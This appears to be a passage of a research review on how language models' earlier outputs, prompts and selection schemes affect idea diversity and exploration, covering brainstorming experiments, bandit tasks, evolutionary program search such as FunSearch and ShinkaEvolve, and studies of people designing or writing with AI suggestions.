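In August 2026, Deng and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model. Its default sessions were more alike than GPT-4o's, with 68 combinations instead of 89, and the first ideas converged the most. But its rate within a session was 0.992, close to GPT-4o's, so whatever made the first ideas more similar did not make the rest of each session much narrower. The researchers suspect that newer post-training, which emphasizes reliability, leads models to the same likely starting points.

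The remedies still worked. Sol reached 198 combinations with ordinary personas, 144 with listing and revising, and 263 with both, compared with 208 for people. Within a session, using both remedies produced a rate of 1.215, also beating the human average. The two kinds of persona now performed more alike. Business figures lowered the rate as much as ordinary personas did (0.815 and 0.816), possibly because a newer model plays a named founder more consistently.

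Gemini 3.1 Pro showed broadly the same pattern, except that listing and revising made first ideas more similar across sessions while increasing the range within them. Ten first ideas covered 7.1 labels, down from 9.1. Apparently, an instruction to be bold can lead different sessions to the same bold idea.

All these figures depend on labels that GPT-4o assigned. When Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled the ideas from GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77% of its labels matched GPT-4o's. Under the new labels, the default sessions were still the least varied and the combined method still produced the most combinations.

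### Showing earlier answers and hiding them

Other experiments include the condition that the fitness study lacks, in which the model cannot see its earlier answers. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that have many acceptable answers. Given the same request ten times in fresh sessions, GPT-4o produced fewer than three meaningfully different answers on average. For instance, when asked for the best car to buy in 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the replies printed in the paper, while eight people named eight different cars.

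The researchers then kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. Over eight answers, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro produced about as much variety as eight people giving one answer each. Rewording the request or adding a general instruction to give unique answers helped only slightly. This suggests that the models needed their earlier answers in the conversation, although the more successful method also included a direct request for a different answer.

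An experiment on school mathematics suggests that this variety can extend to methods as well as wording. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025) had five versions of the Qwen3 model solve each problem several times. The model either wrote every solution independently or saw its earlier solutions and had to produce a different one. The researchers reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps and measured the share that were distinct, so rewording the same calculation did not raise the score.

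Seeing earlier solutions raised this share in all five models. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 35% to 80% while accuracy stayed at 91%. Three of the others lost two to four percentage points of accuracy, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 21 (from 94% to 73%). Some of the loss came from answers that the scoring program could not read. A wrong calculation also counts as a new step, so part of the added variety in the largest model probably has no value. School problems have few good methods, so a model that must keep finding new ones will eventually run out.

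Asking for several solutions in one reply also increased variety, as it did for fitness ideas. However, those replies contained fewer solutions, and a smaller set is less likely to contain repeats.

### Seeing an answer without being told to avoid it

In both of these experiments, the model was given earlier answers and an instruction to differ from them, so either could have caused the improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the two separately. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write very short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Every condition produced 150 responses to each of twelve prompts.

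In most conditions, the model first wrote 150 responses independently, then wrote 150 new ones while being shown some of the first batch. The results cover only the second batch. Half the prompts asked for one new response that was novel and appropriate. The other half also asked for it to stand out from the responses shown or, if none were shown, from other likely responses. The table gives the average distance between responses in a pool, and a higher number means more variety.

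| What the model saw | Ordinary request | Request to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier response | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Its own earlier response | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Its own and one other | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Its own and two others | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| The same three responses every time | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| A broad direction, but no response | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Seeing one earlier response raised the distance by 0.12 under the ordinary request. If models mainly copied what they saw, one would expect the distance to fall. Telling the model to stand out from that response added only another 0.03. The ordinary request did contain the word "new", which gave the model some reason to avoid repetition even without an explicit instruction.

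These figures describe variety between sessions, because each pool contained one response from every two-step session. They show that second answers differ more from one another than first answers do. A model can produce this pattern without any change in its preferences. In a hypothetical case, a model gives one typical answer with probability 0.6 and four others with probability 0.1 each. Two separate sessions give the same first answer 40% of the time. If each session must avoid its own first answer but otherwise keeps the same preferences, the two give the same second answer only 21% of the time, because most sessions have already given the typical answer and must choose among the rest.

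The shared examples are the closest test of a team whose members all read the same material. Before the second batch was written, Ibrahim and colleagues gave all 150 requests the same three responses, chosen to be far apart. The resulting pool was more varied than one written without seeing any responses, which again counts against simple copying. But asking the model to stand out from these three did not help. The researchers also sorted the responses into clusters and measured how evenly each pool covered them. With the instruction to stand out, a pool that had avoided the same three responses needed about 24 responses to cover the clusters as well as 150 ordinary independent ones, while a pool in which each request avoided its own earlier response needed about seven. Sessions that all avoid the same examples may all move to the same alternative.

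### Planning broad directions first

The last row of the table comes from a method that gives the model no earlier responses as examples. Instead, the model lists five broad, distinct directions for answering the task, then writes 30 responses in each direction.

This method, combined with the instruction to stand out, matched the best example-based method on GPT-5.4, where both raised the average distance by 0.17. It did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.25 compared with 0.21) and about equally well on Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.134 compared with 0.128). On GPT-5.4, planning used 1.6 times as many tokens as plain independent writing, while including three earlier responses in each request used 3.7 times as many. The instruction to stand out, used alone, needed only about 10% more tokens than plain writing but had a much smaller effect.

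The cost comparison favours planning partly because the experiment discarded the first 150 responses. Someone in an ordinary brainstorming session would keep them, so producing them would add no cost, although the model would still have to reread them with every request. Showing the model earlier responses also did slightly better than planning on a measure of near-duplicates, the distance from each response to its nearest neighbour. Two responses that follow the same broad direction can still be almost identical.

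Automatic scores showed no general loss of quality from the more varied methods, and the instruction to stand out improved the average score of independent responses from all three models. These scores are less reliable than people's judgements, especially for slogans, where the main score measured only how often a slogan reused common phrases. The experiment made one plan for each pool, at a temperature of zero, so another user with the same model and task would probably get much the same five directions. Planning may therefore be better at varying one user's ideas than at making different users' ideas differ from each other.

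### When earlier output becomes a model to follow

An earlier answer shows a model what an acceptable answer looks like and which answer has already been given. Knowing what has already been given matters more when the task asks for something new. Otherwise, the model has more reason to stay close to what it has written.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports tests on real conversations in which researchers removed or shortened a model's earlier replies. Replacing the replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of the next answer while using about an eighth of the context. When the full replies stayed in the prompt, reasoning errors, invented facts and stylistic quirks sometimes spread from one answer to the next.

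The harm can be greater when a user reveals a task bit by bit. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how a model can misread the task early and keep returning to that reading even after the user has given enough information to correct it. The paper cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which leaving out the model's earlier replies recovered much of the lost accuracy. Persisting with a disproved reading resembles fixation on a first idea, although accuracy does not measure exploration.

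Hiding earlier replies from the model is therefore a sensible precaution when the first attempt may have been wrong. In brainstorming it could backfire, because a model that cannot see its earlier ideas is likely to repeat the most typical one. A short list of those ideas might be a reasonable compromise, since it shows the model which ideas have been used but gives it less detail to imitate. None of these experiments compared such a list with the full text of the ideas.

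A general instruction to avoid familiar answers helps less. Carichon and colleagues found that surprising or negatively framed keywords and encouragement to "think outside the box" made ideas moderately more novel, but ideas from different sessions still converged. A model can also follow an instruction to avoid a product while keeping its form, for instance by proposing a smart jump rope after a smart kettlebell.

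### A dart launcher built in 2023

In an early engineering case, a model kept one idea for too long and dropped another too soon. *ChatGPT as an inventor* describes a 48-hour contest in Trondheim, Norway, in October 2023, in which six pairs of engineers built machines to shoot a foam dart as far as possible. Five pairs made their own decisions, while the sixth followed ChatGPT's instructions on what to build, using mostly GPT-4.

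ChatGPT began with five concepts and recommended compressed air. After a single setback, when the pair could not find a coupling to fit the pump, it dropped that idea and proposed a spring. The spring launcher's range grew from 5 metres to 12 and then stopped improving, but ChatGPT kept suggesting refinements to the same design. It suggested rubber bands only when the pair said that they wanted to test another of the original ideas. The organisers had decided that the pair should do this.

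The researchers call this design fixation, but the outcome makes that label less certain, because the spring worked better than the alternative ChatGPT picked. The rubber-band launcher reached 10 metres and shot crookedly, so the team went back to the spring and finished second with 14.8 metres. Abandoning compressed air may have been the bigger mistake, since the winning team used it to reach 37.7 metres.

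This was a single run with a model that is now three years old. No second ChatGPT team worked without the conversation history, so the run cannot show whether the earlier designs in the prompt caused the persistence. The pair also told ChatGPT how far the dart flew. This feedback showed which ideas had worked and gave ChatGPT a reason to keep working on the spring, whereas a model listing fitness products gets no such feedback.

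## Search tasks in which scored attempts stay in the prompt

When earlier attempts have scores, as in the dart-launcher contest, staying close to the highest-scoring one may be the right choice, but it gives no information about options the model has not tried.

### The trade-off between exploring and exploiting

Computer scientists study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Exploitation means choosing the option with the best record so far, and exploration means trying another to learn more about it.

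Suppose button A pays out 60% of the time and button B 40%, and a player who doesn't know this has 100 presses. The player tries each button once and from then on presses the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A fails and B pays on those first presses. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0, so the player never returns to A and loses about 20 payouts (98 × 0.2). Extra presses would not help, because they would all go to B.

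An algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", avoids this trap by giving little-tried options a bonus. After *t* presses in total, it picks the button with the highest value of

$$Q + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}}$$

where *Q* is the button's average payoff, *N* is the number of times the player has pressed it and *C* sets the size of the bonus. Take *C* = 0.5, and suppose that B has paid on four of nine presses. B's value is 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.70 and A's is 0 + 0.76, so UCB tries A again.

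Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a problem with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In the basic version, the prompt listed every earlier choice and its reward. In five of ten runs, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of its 100 choices. The same failure occurred in 48% of runs with a rule that always pressed the button with the best average, and in 2% with the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm.

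Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt. That prompt included a hint to explore, told the model to reason step by step, and replaced the list with a summary of each button's average and number of presses. In 40 longer runs, this version failed 3% of the time, compared with 12% for the same prompt with the full list. The difference is about one failed run versus five, which could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the list itself did harm. When GPT-4 got the summary without the hint or the instruction to reason, it pressed the button with the best average 99% of the time, and six of ten runs failed.

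With the full list and the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average only about half the time. It tended to choose the same button several rounds in a row, whether or not that button had the best average. This looks more like repeating a pattern in the prompt than greedy selection, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

### Hidden peaks, branches and switches

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three harder tasks with traps that a model is likely to meet early. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven others at most a quarter as high. In another, it explores a tree of 772 points, where some branches start with high rewards and then level off, while others start low and end much higher. In the third, it sets 15 true-or-false switches to satisfy as many of 120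 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of the conditions are identical and require the same four switches to be set correctly, so an attempt with any of those four wrong can score at most a third of the maximum.

The models had 36 or 48 attempts, or up to 60 on the tree task, and every attempt and its score stayed in the prompt. JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with rules that take a few lines of code. For the curve task, the rule uses 80% of its attempts on points spread over the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. The table shows the average best score with 48 attempts, as a share of the maximum. Each arrow goes from the score for one run of 48 attempts to the best score from four separate runs of 12.

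| | Curve | Tree | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, more reasoning | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Simple rule, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The models narrowed their search early. In one failed run on the curve, Qwen2.5 7B spread its first six attempts over the range and made the other 42 near the lower peaks. On the tree, it tended to follow a branch to the end even when the rewards were poor. It also changed only a few switches at a time, although larger changes would have worked better. A random setting gets the four important switches right one time in 16, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of 48 random settings would succeed.

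The comparison favors the simple rules because the same people wrote the rules and designed the traps. This bias doesn't affect the gain from splitting the attempts. An ideal long run would do at least as well as four short ones, since it could make the same 48 attempts, so splitting helps only if long runs waste attempts. For example, if a short run succeeds 10% of the time and a run four times as long succeeds 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of four short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

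Separate runs start in different places, and each has fewer earlier attempts in its prompt to copy. The experiment cannot show which difference mattered more. It is also unclear why replacing the history with a summary helped. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B a new summary every eight attempts, its score on the curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summary still listed every point, and it also identified the gaps between them and included a question about whether the search was stuck. This guidance may have helped more than the shorter history did.

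### Options with suggestive names

A model can also favour an option before it has seen any scores. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and varied only the names. Some names were random strings. Others were ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest") or descriptions that hinted at the reward, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming version. The ranks and descriptions either matched the rewards or were made misleading by swapping the names of the best and worst options.

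The table gives results for a version about recommending clothes. Scores range from 0, if the model always chose the best option, to 1, if it always chose the worst. UCB, which does not use names, scored 0.15.

| | Random names | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
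| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

OLMo chose the option called "Highest" every time, although that option's payoff was 25 and trying each alternative once would have revealed a higher one. A model may treat a payoff of 25 as acceptable when it has no other payoff for comparison. When Austin and colleagues made all the payoffs negative, the models explored much more, which suggests that their choices depended on a payoff's sign instead of how it compared with the alternatives.

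Warning the models that the names might mislead them increased exploration slightly, and adding a direct instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both changes usually improved results when the names were misleading and worsened them when the names were helpful. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the failures with misleading names are too large to be noise. Earlier attempts did not cause these failures, because the names influenced the models from their first choice.

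### Training that makes models greedier

Training a model on bandit problems can improve its average results, but the improvement can hide worse exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5 in several ways and tested them on 64 problems of 300 choices each. The most successful 7-billion-parameter version was rewarded whenever its choice matched UCB's. It picked the best option 85.7% of the time, compared with 63.1% before training and 80.6% for UCB.

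However, in five problems (7.8%), this version never chose the best option again after the first 50 choices. UCB failed in this way in two problems (3.1%), and the untrained model in none. These counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but all four training methods produced some failures of this kind.

The trained model's written reasoning suggests a possible cause, since it usually stated a formula like UCB's but with ln(*N* + 1) in place of ln *t*. Under UCB's formula, an option's bonus grows while the player neglects it, but under the altered one it stays the same. In the two-button example, A's value would remain at 0.42, and if B kept giving a reward 40% of the time, the player would press B thousands of times before trying A again. Chen and colleagues explain that UCB itself mostly picks the option with the best average late in a run, so a model can earn most of the reward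 by learning to do only that. This strategy works well on average over many problems but is risky for someone with a single important problem.

### How far the results extend to current models

None of these experiments tested a current frontier model with its full reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning on the hidden-peak tasks. More reasoning helped GPT-5 nano on one of those tasks, the curve, but hurt GPT-5 mini on all three.

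Newer models probably do better on simple bandits. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, matched UCB when the options had random names. An agent that can run code could also write the few lines that UCB needs. Whether models explore well when they have to invent the options is a harder question, because no standard formula gives a bonus to an idea nobody has had yet.

### FunSearch

Program search is a practical test of this. A model reads earlier programs that scored well and writes a new one, and then an automatic evaluator runs and scores it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced a system of this kind called FunSearch. One of its problems was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with three values per dimension such that no three points lie on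 a line. The model wrote only one function, which set the order in which a fixed program tried to add points. The search went as follows:

1. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs, called islands, which all began with the same simple program. For each prompt, it picked one island at random.
2. It grouped the island's programs by their scores on the test inputs, and chose groups with a probability that rose with the score. Within a group, it favoured shorter programs.
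3. It put two programs in the prompt, labelled as versions 0 and 1 in order of score, followed by an empty version 2 for the model to complete.
4. It ran the new program and, if the program worked, added it to the same island.
5. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island.

The probability of choosing group *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, was

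$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

A group that scores one point more than the only other group has a 73% chance of selection when *T* = 1 and a 98% chance when *T* = 0.25, so a lower *T* makes the search greedier. FunSearch lowered *T* as an island filled up and periodically raised it again.

Step 3 deliberately uses examples to steer the model. Two example programs worked better than one, and adding more helped little. The islands keep one successful line of programs from taking over everywhere at once, but the restarts copy successful programs into half of the islands, making the islands more alike.

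FunSearch found a cap set (a set of points with no three on a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It did so in only four of 140 runs, and the project's experiments typically used about a million samples from the model. A single stalled run is therefore weak evidence about whether the method works.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from single functions to whole programs. The system uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to produce a wide range of ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, for more considered suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). It balances high scores against variety with techniques such as islands and MAP-Elites, an archive of dissimilar solutions (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

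*RankEvolve* (2026), which applies program search to search engines, describes such an archive. Each island has a grid whose axes are code length and distance from the other programs. Each cell holds at most one program, and a new program can enter only if the cell is empty or the new program scores higher than the one already there. An unusual program with a mediocre score can survive because it competes only with programs in the same cell.

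ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, designed to need far fewer samples, changes how the search picks a parent, the program that the model will modify. One of its methods gives each program a weight of

$$w_i = \sigma\big(\lambda(F_i - F_{\text{median}})\big) \times \frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

where *F*ᵢ is the program's score, *N*ᵢ is the number of programs already derived from it, and σ squeezes the score into a range from 0 to 1. A top program with a score term of 0.9 and eight descendants has a weight of 0.1. A median program without descendants has a weight of 0.5, so the search is five times as likely to pick it.

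The prompt also includes other programs from the same island, some chosen for their scores and some at random. ShinkaEvolve then compares the new code with the island's existing programs. If the embedding similarity exceeds 0.95, another model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the system rejects it without running it.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) leaves more of these choices to the model. An agent receives a list of the best program in each cell of its grid, with scores and short descriptions, plus some candidates from neighbouring islands, and decides which to open and use. This design would suit a test of whether short descriptions cause less fixation than full programs.

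### Copying the programs in the prompt

A program search can stall because the model copies the programs it sees. Removing those programs from the prompt tests this directly. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. The first sampled programs independently from Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best. The second generated a batch of programs, put a random selection of the working ones into the next prompts, and repeated this for a few rounds. The third, ShinkaEvolve, favours high-scoring programs. The table counts the problems on which each method found the better result.

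| Comparison | First better | Tied | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier programs vs none | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve vs none | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve vs random earlier programs | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Seeing earlier programs helped more often than it hurt, so copying did not generally ruin the search. But the advantage was small, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The test also measured the best score, not the variety of the programs, and variety could have fallen without lowering the best score.

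Copying is easier to see when the search starts from a good program. Lange and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve the best solutions that another agent had written for ten programming contests. It improved them by about 2.3% on average, but the new programs often stayed close to the originals, and the researchers suspected that the search depended too much on its starting point. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports a case in which a simple starting program led to a better final result than a stronger one, which had restricted exploration. In another case, the search got stuck because the starting program was too simple. The paper recommends starting from three to five different programs.

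Which programs the prompt includes may matter more than how many. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared prompts containing only the parent's ancestors with prompts containing two or three other programs instead. On a problem about packing circles into a square, only the prompts with other programs led to better results than AlphaEvolve's. This fits the prediction that examples from different families narrow a search less than examples from a single family.

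### Selecting too greedily

If the system always selected the same examples, the search would be narrow even if the model used them well. Lange and colleagues tested this on circle packing by always choosing the highest-scoring program as the parent. The search improved quickly and then levelled off, while the weighted method above kept improving. Always using the initial program as the parent gave the worst results, so some preference for good programs was useful.

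*DeltaEvolve* (2026) tests the effects of example programs and their scores separately in an AlphaEvolve-style system. Hiding the scores made little difference, but replacing the best programs with random ones from the history made performance collapse, even when the scores were shown. The model apparently learned more from the code than from the scores.

In contrast to that collapse, random selection succeeded in the experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, which drew only on working programs from the latest batch and began with a batch of independent attempts. A random draw from a whole history can return weak programs from the start of the search. Dropping old and broken programs may therefore provide much of the benefit of selection without committing the search to a few winners.

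### When the first guesses are already alike

Islands and careful selection cannot add ideas that the model never generates. All the islands in FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve start from the same program, so they will develop in similar ways if the model keeps generating the same change. This can happen even without an example in the prompt, since fresh sessions in the fitness experiment produced similar output.

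Rejecting near-duplicate programs before they are run saves compute. Lange and colleagues found that this substantially improved results on circle packing, and that adding a second model's judgement helped little. *TurboEvolve* (2026) instead asks for several distinct programs in one reply, which avoids repeating a long prompt and is less likely to produce the same program again.

Repetition remains common even with such devices. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, and found that about 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Some of these additions were probably sensible reversals of bad changes. The most common edit was tuning a number, although structural changes were more likely to raise a program's score. These patterns could come from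 the model's habits or from the programs in its prompt, and separating the two would require testing prompts without earlier programs.

New information from outside the search helps when the model has run out of ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a search for better predictions about molecules that started at a score of 0.791. Using only its own knowledge, the model reached 0.797 with its first generation of changes and then stopped improving. When it could also consult the research literature, it reached 0.815 by the fifth generation.

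The wording of the problem can have a similar effect. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower values are better, every method improved the known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, including the one whose prompts never included an earlier program.

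## Experiments on people who solve problems with AI suggestions

When people ask a model for ideas, its output serves as an example they may fixate on. They have often already seen another example, such as a picture in the brief, and the model can give it back to them in a new form.

### Chatbot avatars drawn with Midjourney

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch avatars for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot, drawing as many different ideas as they could in 20 minutes. The participants averaged 26 years old and included students of art, business, computer science and engineering.

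Every participant's brief included an example avatar, a boxy robot captioned "for reference only". Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues later checked the sketches for 14 of the robot's features, including distinctive ones such as an antenna, a gripper and a heart, and ordinary ones such as eyes, a mouth and legs. Twenty people worked without further help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, an image generator that returned four pictures for each prompt. Raters counted the copied features and sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types.

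The first row of the table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical model, converted to percentages. The other rows give the model's probability that a tool made the outcome worse than it would have been with no support.

| | No support | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features in a typical sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| Probability of more copying | – | 98% | over 99% |
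| Probability of fewer sketches | – | 98% | 76% |
| Probability of less variety | – | 92% | 86% |
| Probability of lower originality | – | 80% | 97% |

Midjourney almost certainly increased copying, from about three of the 14 features to about five. The evidence for the other outcomes is weaker. Midjourney users drew fewer sketches, probably because prompting took up some of their 20 minutes. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the time spent sketching. Midjourney likely reduced originality too, but only by a tiny amount. For the average sketch in the unsupported group, 86% of the other participants had drawn nothing of the same type, compared with 83% for the average sketch in the Midjourney group.

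Image search increased copying nearly as much as Midjourney did, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Looking at pictures of any kind may be enough to increase copying. All three groups saw the example, so the experiment measures whether a tool strengthened the example's influence, but not how much influence the example had to begin with.

### From the example to the prompt, the images and the next sketch

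Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues then looked at where in the process the copying began. The Midjourney group wrote 117 prompts, of which 44% contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring". The most frequent word was "robot", which appeared in the example but not in the brief's text. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a word from the brief or a robot-related term. One participant, for example, began with "kind loving caring robot".

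These prompts produced 468 images, 44% of which showed humanoid robots similar to the example. People then drew what they saw. One participant described the method as "just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

To measure the last step, the researchers looked at the 82 sketches that people drew after seeing at least one set of images. They compared the number of the example's features in each sketch with the number in the images shown just before it. The correlation was 0.56, so sketches tended to have more of the example's features when the preceding images did.

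But the participants chose their own prompts, so the correlation doesn't prove that the images shaped the sketches. Someone who has already decided to draw a robot will type "robot", see robots, and draw the robot they would have drawn anyway. The 82 sketches also came from no more than 20 people, so a few participants who liked robots could account for much of the correlation. A better test would show some participants images generated from another person's prompts. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the experiment does show that access to Midjourney increased copying, but not which step was responsible.

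The feature count also misses people who fixated on something other than the example. One participant entered the prompt "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces that closely followed Midjourney's pictures. The sketches scored low for fixation because they shared few features with the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". Using the generator did not always keep people on one idea, though. Another participant moved from dragons to a robot Einstein and then to an abstract design that resembled neither.

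### Similar ideas from different users

Two other experiments from 2024 measured how much people's responses differed from each other's, which a count of copied features cannot show. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) analysed results from 33 people, who each used ChatGPT 3.5 for two tasks and Oblique Strategies for two others. Oblique Strategies is a deck of cards with abstract advice such as "Turn it upside down". The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak.

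People produced more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, in more categories and in more detail, but felt less responsible for them. Different people's ideas were also more alike with ChatGPT, while each person's own ideas were no more alike with one tool than with the other. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different users and did not make individual users more fixated. However, no one worked unaided, so the cards may have made different people's ideas less alike, instead of ChatGPT making them more alike.

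*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for young readers. One group had no AI help, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of the writers who could ask for ideas, 88% did. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI.

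| Change compared with unaided writers | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (suitability and publishing potential) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the other stories in the group | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Similarity to an AI idea | +4.3 points | +4.1 points |

The similarity scores are cosines multiplied by 100. The increase of 0.87 is about 11% of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was 8.1 points. The improvement in ratings came mostly from people who had scored low on a separate creativity test. With up to five ideas available, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, who gained little from the AI.

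The AI's ideas anchored the writers to some extent, since their stories moved closer to those ideas. Separate sessions of a model tend to produce similar ideas, so this anchoring probably helped make the stories more alike. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* reports that later studies by Doshi, Hauser and their co-workers, including one on humorous captions, also found better individual work and a narrower collective range.

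Pooling more research gives a smaller estimate of the loss of diversity than the first reviews did. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, put the loss at 0.86 standard deviations, but from only six observations. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 estimates from 19 studies and found a small effect, reported as 0.33 in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker on open tasks, such as finding uses for a paperclip.

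### GPT-5 mini and prizes for originality

Many early experiments gave people a fixed list of suggestions and no particular reason to be original. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories in one experiment and 400 people write sales pitches for a digital camera in another. Half the participants in each experiment could converse freely with GPT-5 mini while they wrote. Half could win a bonus for being more original than others, while the rest could earn one for technical quality.

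People still wrote more similar texts with GPT-5 mini than without it. The difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 comparisons across both experiments, both kinds of bonus and seven embedding measures. But the participants' own work reduced the similarity considerably. The model's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were. Many of the story drafts began with somebody waking up, and participants revised them or asked for something different.

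In the camera experiment, rewarding originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven measures, but still not as varied as unaided ones. In the smaller story experiment, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. People who could win the originality bonus kept using the model but copied less of its text. In the camera experiment, the median share of a pitch that matched the model's wording was 67% in this group and 87% in the group rewarded for quality. The originality bonus was scarce and competitive, so the competition itself may have contributed to these effects. Technical quality was somewhat lower with the originality bonus.

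In the story experiment, people who copied little from the model wrote stories about as varied as those of unaided writers. This suggests that using a model doesn't have to narrow the results. But people chose how much to copy, and those who copied little might have had strong ideas already and written original stories anyway. Participants with more experience of AI copied more, so experience didn't seem to protect against the narrowing.

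GPT-5 mini is newer than the models in the other experiments on writers, but it's unclear whether newer models generally make users' ideas more or less alike. When models worked without users, Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer ones mostly lost less diversity. But Deng and colleagues found that sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol were more alike than sessions of GPT-4o.

### Designers whose work improved

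*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports that AI reduced fixation in a laboratory experiment and a field experiment. The laboratory participants were design students, whom the researchers treated as experts, and students of other subjects at the same university. Generative AI made both groups' work much more creative while they were looking for ideas. When they turned an idea into a finished design, AI still helped the non-designers, but design students who used it took 57% longer than those who didn't, and their work was no more creative. In the field experiment, professional designers used a newer tool for a regional promotion. It also helped them at the ideas stage but slowed them down later.

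The researchers think AI introduces ideas outside a designer's usual range, but then interrupts experts' established way of finishing a design. This interruption resembles the Einstellung effect, because experts lose time when they cannot use their practised method.

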